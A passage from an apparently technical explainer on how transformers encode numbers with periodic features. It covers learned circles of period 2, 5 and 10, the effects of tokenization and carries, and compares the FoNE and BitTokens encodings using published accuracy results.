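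A circle of period 7 gives the wrong result for 812 + 395 when sums wrap at 1,000. The remainders of 812 and 395 after division by 7 are 0 and 3, which add up to 3. That is the remainder of the full sum, 1,207, but the wrapped answer, 207, has a remainder of 4 because subtracting 1,000 changes the remainder. A network could correct for this every time a sum wraps, but it doesn't have to with periods that divide 1,000, such as 2, 5, 8, 10, 100 or 1,000 itself.

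The equation also doesn't require any period above 1,000, because each piece of the answer has only 1,000 possible values and the model never has to output the whole sum as one token. A circle of period 10,000 would encode information that no single piece contains.

In single-token addition with sums up to 999, no sum wraps around, so adding two numbers' remainders gives the correct remainder of their sum for every period, including 7. Fu and colleagues point out that the training examples would look the same whether the task were addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111. Training therefore doesn't favor 10 over any other period, which fits the scattered peaks in those runs.

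Fu and colleagues give a less convincing argument for why the multi-token runs settled on periods 2, 5 and 10. The models use the same matrix for number embeddings and for logits, so the need to separate 1,000 possible answers acts directly on the embeddings. Fu and colleagues reason that this raises the power at period 1,000 and its fractions, and therefore at every period that divides 1,000. But with 1,000 number tokens, period 1,000 and its fractions include every wave a Fourier transform can detect, so any set of clearly different embeddings would have plenty of this power, with or without a peak at period 10.

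The way Llama 3's tokenizer splits numbers may explain the periods 2, 5 and 10. The equation holds exactly only when the pieces line up at the thousands. The tokenizer cuts three-digit pieces from the left, so the last piece has two digits in an eight-digit answer and one digit in a seven-digit answer. These shorter pieces wrap at 100 and 10, while a full piece wraps at 1,000. Periods 2, 5 and 10 divide all three numbers, so they work for a last piece of any length. A period such as 8 or 125 divides only 1,000, so it works only for a full piece.

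Baeumel and colleagues provide separate evidence that how the answer is split into tokens matters more than how the operands are split. In their three-digit addition task, models that wrote the answer one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, while those that wrote it as one token often failed to converge. The tokenization of the operands made much less difference. Even among the five best checkpoints for each design, models that used one token for every number averaged 85.3% correct, compared with 100% for models that used single digits throughout.

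### Six-digit tokens and other number bases

The nine-digit and three-digit runs differ in both number size and tokenizer. To separate these effects, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one that split numbers into three-digit pieces and one that gave most numbers of up to six digits a single token each. Only the model with three-digit pieces developed the peaks and readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10.

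This comparison has its own weakness, because a tokenizer with a token for nearly every number below a million needs about 1,000 times as many number tokens, so the model sees each one far less often. That rarity alone could prevent it from learning good embeddings. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on addition and multiplication, with numbers split into pieces of one, two or three digits. When they trained from scratch, single digits consistently needed the least data, which they attribute to how often each token occurs. The three-digit runs of Fu and colleagues avoid this problem because their 1,000 number tokens appear very often, yet circles for 2, 5 and 10 still failed to form.

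Changing the number base tests whether the periods come from the way people write numbers. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases:

| Base | Remainders a linear probe can read |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

The base-15 result is strong evidence that transformers have no built-in preference for periods 2 and 10. A piece of a base-15 number wraps around to zero at a power of 15, which is always divisible by 3, 5 and 15.

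In base 16, the model's peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies rather than at the periods 2, 4, 8 and 16 expected from the equation. Fu and colleagues explain this by coprime factors, which share no divisor greater than 1. Because 10 is 2 × 5, a network can split addition modulo 10 into two smaller, independent problems, one modulo 2 and one modulo 5. Addition modulo 15 splits the same way, into problems modulo 3 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 can't be split this way because all factors of 16 greater than 1 are even.

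That explanation leaves some questions open. In base 16, the last digit of a sum is still odd exactly when one operand is odd and the other even, so a circle of period 2 would be useful. The small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 also learned circles, even though 113 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. Fu and colleagues also don't report how accurately the base-16 model added, or how many digits each of its tokens held. If it never learned to add, the missing circles would be weak evidence about the effect of the base.

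A network may not learn periodic features even when they would be useful for its task. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares two-layer transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers, producing the answer one digit at a time. Each digit is a remainder after division by 10. One model was trained with worked steps that the researchers gradually removed. It reached 100% accuracy and represented the digits with periods 2, 5 and 10. The other was trained on the same task with only questions and answers. It got less than 1% of problems right, and its digit representations showed no clear pattern.

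### Range from pieces and carries

A model that adds numbers in three-digit pieces can handle larger numbers by using more pieces. Two pieces cover all numbers below a million, three cover those below a billion, and six cover those below 10^18. The same circles work in each case, so the model doesn't need longer periods.

The carry then becomes critical. Circles whose periods divide 1,000 can't supply it, because 207 and 1,207 have the same position on each of them. To decide whether 812 + 395 reaches 1,000, the model needs some measure of size, such as the local estimate that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B. The magnitude component is therefore still needed, but only over the fixed range from 0 to 1,999, however long the number is.

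A sum of exactly 999 is especially hard, because whether that piece produces a carry depends on the pieces below it. Two random three-digit pieces sum to 999 once in 1,000 cases, while two random single digits sum to 9 once in ten. Long chains of carries are therefore much rarer with larger pieces.

Language models write "726" before "207", so they also need the carry early. Baeumel and colleagues measured how much this order makes models work ahead by comparing answers written hundreds digit first with answers written units first. When the hundreds digit came first, linear probes could read the second digit just before the answer 29% of the time with single-digit operands and 69% with single-token operands, compared with 11% and 12% when the units came first. Carries also seem to slow learning. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026),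 a transformer trained on five-digit addition learned the units digit, which needs no incoming carry, much faster than the others.

Very small networks can extend a carry rule well beyond the numbers they trained on. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (*A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, 2025) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step with the same weights, on three-digit numbers in bases 3 to 5. The networks were nearly perfect on six-digit numbers and still accurate on ten-digit ones. In base 5, they trained on numbers below 125 and were tested on numbers up to about 9.8 million, with an internal state of only five values. However, the researchers presented the digits from each column together, starting with the units, so the networks never had to work out which digits belonged in the same column.

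Transformers usually have to learn which pieces of the two numbers match, and this can fail abruptly. Zhejian Zhou's team fine-tuned a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters on addition with operands of up to ten digits, then tested it on 5,000 problems in which one operand had 11 to 15 digits. It got none exactly right. In several cases, fine-tuned models ignored the digits beyond the trained length. For 83,186,863,480 + 3, a model dropped the final 0, added 3 to the first ten digits and answered 8,318,686,351. It added the digits it used correctly, but the result was about a tenth of the right answer. A longer period would not have prevented this error, because the model had lined up the wrong digits.

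It is uncertain how far this account applies to large pretrained models. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on addition, with two seeds per optimizer, and did not alter the circles to check that the models used them. Many larger models also have separate matrices for embeddings and logits, which weakens the direct effect of the answers on the embeddings during training. Models such as Llama 3 learn from both ordinary text and written arithmetic. Either source can produce periods 2, 5 and 10, so finding those periods in the embeddings does not show which source they came from. The best sign that such models also process numbers piece by piece is that probes can recover the earlier pieces of a long number from its last token.

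## Number encodings built with more periods

The trained models described so far seem to handle large numbers by using more pieces rather than longer periods. This may be because codes with long periods work badly or because ordinary training doesn't require them. Researchers can test the first explanation by designing a periodic code by hand and training a model to calculate with it instead of ordinary number tokens.

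In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a number encoding with more periods, called Fourier Number Embedding. They explain on the project's website that periods of 2, 5 and 10 give 1 and 11 the same code, so they added periods of 100, 1,000 and so on. Four of the five authors also wrote the 2024 paper that found circles in GPT-2-XL.

### Encoding and decoding 4,725

FoNE gives every number a single token. A parser finds the numbers in a text and replaces each with the same special token. An encoder then calculates one cosine–sine pair for each digit, using powers of ten as the periods, and adds these values to the special token's embedding. For 4,725 the pairs are:

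| Period | Remainder of 4,725 | Phase | Cosine, sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 180° | −1, 0 |
| 100 | 25 | 90° | 0, 1 |
| 1,000 | 725 | 261° | −0.156, −0.988 |
| 10,000 | 4,725 | 170.1° | −0.985, 0.172 |

The step from 4,725 to 4,726 is only 0.036° on the longest circle, but in a nested code like this one the shorter circles supply the last digits:

- The circle of period 10 shows that the last digit is 5.
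- On the circle of period 100, the ten numbers ending in 5 are 36° apart, and the one at 90° is 25.
- On the circle of period 1,000, the ten numbers ending in 25 are again 36° apart, and the one at 261° is 725.
- On the circle of period 10,000, the neighbours of 4,725 among the numbers ending in 725 are 3,725 at 134.1° and 5,725 at 206.1°.

Each circle in FoNE has to be accurate only to within 18°, however long its period. FoNE uses the circle with the longest period in place of a magnitude component. The designer has to fix the maximum number of digits in advance. With four circles, 14,725 would have the same encoding as 4,725.

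The model's answers use a different format. At the last layer, the decoder takes two entries of the vector for the units digit, the next two for the tens digit, and so on. It compares each pair with ten fixed marks for the digits 0 to 9, spaced 36° apart, and picks the closest. To output 4,725, the model has to produce angles near 180° (for 5), 72° (for 2), 252° (for 7) and 144° (for 4).

A model that passed its input phases straight to the output would get the thousands digit of 4,725 wrong. On the longest circle, 4,725 is at 170.1°, which is closer to the mark for 5 (180°) than to the mark for 4 (144°). The input circles are smooth, like the circle of period 100 in the helix, while the output circles have only ten positions. To convert one into the other, the network has to remove the 26.1° that the lower digits, 725, add on the thousands circle. Smooth circles let a model add without carrying,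 but in FoNE the model still has to do some of that work when it writes the digits.

In training, the model predicts each digit as a separate choice among ten, and the loss is the average over the digits. The model produces the whole answer in one step.

### Results on numbers of up to eight digits

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to do arithmetic, using different number encodings. They chose the best learning rate for each encoding and counted only exact answers as correct. Their main task was adding numbers with up to six digits, three of them after the decimal point, such as 934.585.

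With FoNE, a model with 38 million parameters reached 99% accuracy on this task after training on 6,400 examples, and 100% after 51,200. With one token per digit, or with Llama 3's three-digit tokens, the same kind of model needed 409,600 examples to reach 99%, 64 times as many as with FoNE.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model with about 1 billion parameters, on the same data. The 38-million-parameter FoNE model did better at addition, subtraction and multiplication. In decimal addition, it overtook the larger model with 3,200 training examples.

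The next table compares the encodings in small models on three tasks (exact answers, in %).

| Encoding | Decimal addition | Five-digit subtraction | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100 | 100 | 98.56 |
| One token per digit | 99.85 | 99.71 | 81.21 |
| Llama 3 pieces | 97.94 | 91.66 | 8.05 |
| xVal | 0.44 | 3.41 | 0 |

xVal, the encoding that multiplies one learned vector by the number's value, has only a magnitude component. Its predictions follow the size of the answer well, but the exact answer is almost always wrong. In decimal addition, a single line would have to separate about two million possible sums.

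Besides using circles, FoNE differs from ordinary tokens by putting all the digits in one vector, lining up matching places and letting the model answer in one step. Zhou and colleagues also tried a plain list of digit values, with 567 written as 5, 6 and 7 in three entries. It reached 99.3% accuracy in decimal addition, which suggests that this layout accounts for much of FoNE's final accuracy. But the list took 100 passes through the data to get there, while FoNE did better after six. The model using the list often confused 8 with 9, which the researchers attribute to normalization, since it makes 888 and 999 look nearly the same. On a circle, the digit depends on the ratio of two entries, which rescaling doesn't change.

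Another experiment created aliases on purpose by basing the periods on 5 instead of 10. The model could then no longer separate digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7. It answered 934.030 instead of 934.585 and 6,201.003 instead of 1,756.008, with every wrong digit exactly 5 away from the right one. Accuracy in decimal addition fell to 1.52%, close to the 1.6% expected from guessing between two candidates for each of six digits. Errors from true aliasing can therefore be easy to recognize, and the errors of pretrained models on long sums do not have this regularity.

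### Sixty digits and unseen lengths

Each additional digit takes two more entries in the vector, so 6 digits take 12 entries and 15 digits take 30, a small fraction of a residual stream with thousands of entries.

Extra circles reduce precision somewhat. If normalization keeps the total length of the code fixed, each circle has to shrink as more are added. Going from 4 circles to 16 halves the radius of each and roughly halves the smallest distance between the codes for two numbers, so the same noise causes more errors.

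Another limit is that a program can round a large number when storing it, before encoding it, and the error affects the circles with the shortest periods first. The 64-bit floating-point format holds only about 15 decimal digits exactly. For example, it stores 9,007,199,254,740,993 as 9,007,199,254,740,992, so the circle of period 10 shows a 2 instead of a 3, while the circles with long periods hardly change.

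Zhou and colleagues avoid this by splitting long numbers into groups of five digits. Each group gets its own circles, with periods from 10 to 100,000, and the encoder places the groups side by side in the same token. An eight-layer transformer trained with this encoding to add numbers of up to 60 digits averaged 97.42% accuracy across operand lengths. A 60-digit number takes 120 entries, and no circle has a period above 100,000. Even this hand-built code therefore represents numbers in pieces above 15 digits. Splitting them is a practical choice, since a program could also calculate the phases of longer circles from the written digits.

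The training data for that experiment covered all combinations of lengths up to 60 digits. To test on numbers longer than those in training, the researchers combined FoNE with Abacus embeddings, which mark each digit's place within its number. They trained on operands of up to 10 digits and tested on up to 50, and the combination beat Abacus alone with all three random seeds. But here every digit was a separate token and FoNE encoded only the values 0 to 9, so the extra length came from the position information rather than from longer periods.

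Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested long periods on unseen lengths more directly. Their encoder combines three parts:

- circles whose periods are the powers of ten from 10⁻³ to 10¹²
- a small network that receives the logarithm of the number's size, log₁₀(|x| + 1)
- a vector for the sign

Every whole number has the same phase on the circles with periods up to 1, which leaves twelve useful circles with a combined range of 10¹². The logarithm adds a rough measure of size, but it differs by only 0.00004 between 1,000,037 and 1,000,137, so the circles are needed to tell them apart.

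The researchers fine-tuned several pretrained models on addition and tested them on longer operands (exact answers, in %).

| Model and longest operand in training | Input | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Text only | 30.18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Encoder and digit columns | 99.50 | 58.34 | 1.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Text only | 94.44 | 0.10 | 0 |
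| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Text and encoder | 97.69 | 26.65 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Text only | 76.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Text and encoder | 98.50 | 73.40 | 10.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Text and digit positions | 91.80 | 72.85 | 34.20 |

The encoder alone does not explain the gains. GPT-2 also received the digits of both operands lined up in columns, and a separate decoder produced its answers. Llama and Qwen kept their normal text tokens, but extra training objectives encouraged their activations to represent carries, digit places and answer length.

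Aliasing in the input code can't explain GPT-2's failures. Its longest test operands had ten digits, so every operand and sum was far below 10¹² and had its own set of phases, but accuracy still fell to 1.36%.

A more likely cause is that training never used most of each long circle. Operands below one million cover only 36° of the circle of period 10 million and 0.036° of the circle of period 10 billion, so the network had no examples to teach it what the other phases mean. A code can therefore have a range of 10¹² even though the model using it has learned only a small part of that range.

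Barman and colleagues also probed Llama-3.2-1B while it added numbers from 0 to 999. With the encoder and the extra objectives, a linear probe read the last digit of the sum correctly 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7% with text alone. It read the last two digits correctly only 9.6% of the time, against 1% by chance. The model still failed on longer numbers despite better access to the last digit. For Qwen, explicit digit-position information helped more than the encoder on operands three or four digits longer, which again suggests that alignment is a main obstacle.

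### The BitTokens criticism

Kreitner and colleagues argue that sinusoidal codes have a different weakness, multiplication. They set nine requirements for a number encoding. It should:

1. use one token per number
2. give each value exactly one code
3. reflect the order of numbers and the distances between them
4. cover the range and precision that the task needs
5. survive normalization
6. work in low-precision formats
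7. change smoothly with the value
8. withstand noise
9. allow a network to learn the main arithmetic operations

They judge that FoNE meets the first eight requirements and fails the last, while xVal fails on range and on low precision, and therefore on arithmetic too. They are generous to FoNE on the third requirement, because the four-circle code places 4,725 about as far from 4,726 as from 5,725 (a distance of 0.62 in both cases). The code reflects which digits differ much better than how far apart the values are.

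Multiplying numbers encoded as phases can magnify errors. On the circle of period 100, 47 is at 169.2° and 25 is at 90°. Adding these angles gives the phase of the sum. The product, 1,175, is at 270°. To compute that phase, a network would have to multiply the phase of 47 by 25, which gives 4,230°, or eleven full turns plus 270°. An error of 1° in the phase of 47 would then become an error of 25°, more than the 18° that FoNE's input circles can tolerate.

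Kreitner and colleagues conclude that to multiply two numbers, a network must decode the circles into digits, multiply the digits, carry, and encode the result again. Part of their proof states that each circle of the product depends on nearly all the circles of both factors. This is too strong for whole numbers, because the last digit of 47 × 25 depends only on the 7 and the 5, but it holds for the circles with the longest periods. They also tried encoding the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into adding angles but makes adding the numbers hard. Their attempts to let a model switch between the two encodings failed.

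Their alternative, BitTokens, uses the 64 binary digits (bits) of the standard 64-bit floating-point format, one per vector entry. In this format, 4,725 is 1.001001110101 (in binary) × 2¹². One bit gives the sign, 11 bits give the exponent, here 12, and 52 bits give the binary digits after the point. The exponent in effect gives the number's magnitude on a logarithmic scale, and the other bits supply the detail. The encoder also appends the bits of the number's reciprocal, which helps with division.

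BitTokens does not fully meet the smoothness requirement. If the right answer is 7 (0111 in binary), a prediction of 8 (1000) gets all four bits wrong, while a prediction of 3 (0011) gets only one wrong. The training loss is therefore lower for 3, even though 8 is closer to 7.

Kreitner and colleagues compared the encodings by training models with 117 million parameters on text and six number tasks at once. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

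| Encoding | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitTokens | 97.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 99.8 |
| One token per digit | 96.2 | 78.4 | 51.4 | 95.5 |
| Three-digit pieces | 92.6 | 29.0 | 37.9 | 92.7 |
| FoNE | 76.7 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 57.4 |
| xVal | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0 |

xVal did this badly even though the researchers put its inputs on a logarithmic scale so that the whole range would fit.

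FoNE scores low in multiplication, as the argument predicts, but other results in the same paper weaken the case that sinusoids are the cause. When the researchers rebuilt BitTokens in base 10, its average number of correct leading digits in multiplication fell from about 15 to about 8, compared with 4.5 for FoNE. Much of the gap between the two encodings therefore seems to come from the choice of base. BitTokens also depended on a curriculum that moved from easy problems to hard ones. Without it, BitTokens averaged about 5.8 correct digits in multiplication and FoNE about 4.3.

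The result for addition is harder to explain, because circles are supposed to make addition easy. FoNE reached 100% in its designers' tests but 76.7% here. The numbers here were much longer and had signs. This version of FoNE marked negative numbers with a separate minus token, so the model had to work out when to add and when to subtract. It also had 49 circles, 17 for whole-number digits and 32 for decimal places. If the code has a fixed total length, each circle has less than a third of the radius it would have in a code with four. A small network may also fail to learn to produce 15 correct digits, even though the formula for adding phases is simple.

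The April 2026 version of *FoNE* does not address this criticism. Its results do show that a model can multiply short numbers using sinusoidal codes, with 100% accuracy on three-digit factors and 98.56% on four-digit ones. Encoding a whole number in a single token, as both FoNE and BitTokens do, has a separate drawback. When Kreitner and colleagues trained models only to calculate the mean of a list, those with one token per digit got about 14 digits right on average, compared with 8 for BitTokens and 7 for FoNE. A model that writes its answer in several steps can use the earlier digits to help calculate the later ones.

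### Adding the circles to a pretrained model

A designer can thus extend the range by adding one period at a time, and a network can learn to calculate with the resulting encoding. FoNE's designers built in the long periods and removed the ordinary number tokens, so this does not show that pretrained models have circles with such long periods.

Zhou and colleagues tested a simplified FoNE in a more typical setting by adding it to a pretrained Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. They kept the tokenizer, which splits a number such as 4,725 into "472" and "5", and gave each piece its own Fourier code through a learned projection. They then trained this model and an unmodified copy on the same 15 billion tokens of mathematical text.

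| Task | Unmodified copy | With simplified FoNE |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit addition | 51.35% | 59.00% |
| Five-digit addition | 29.40% | 35.75% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 29.60% | 39.90% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 24.95% | 33.95% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 38%. A cleaner encoding of each piece helped in all four tasks, but the modified model still got 41% of the four-digit sums and 64% of the five-digit sums wrong. If the model made full use of the new encoding, most of its errors must come from combining the pieces rather than from telling them apart.
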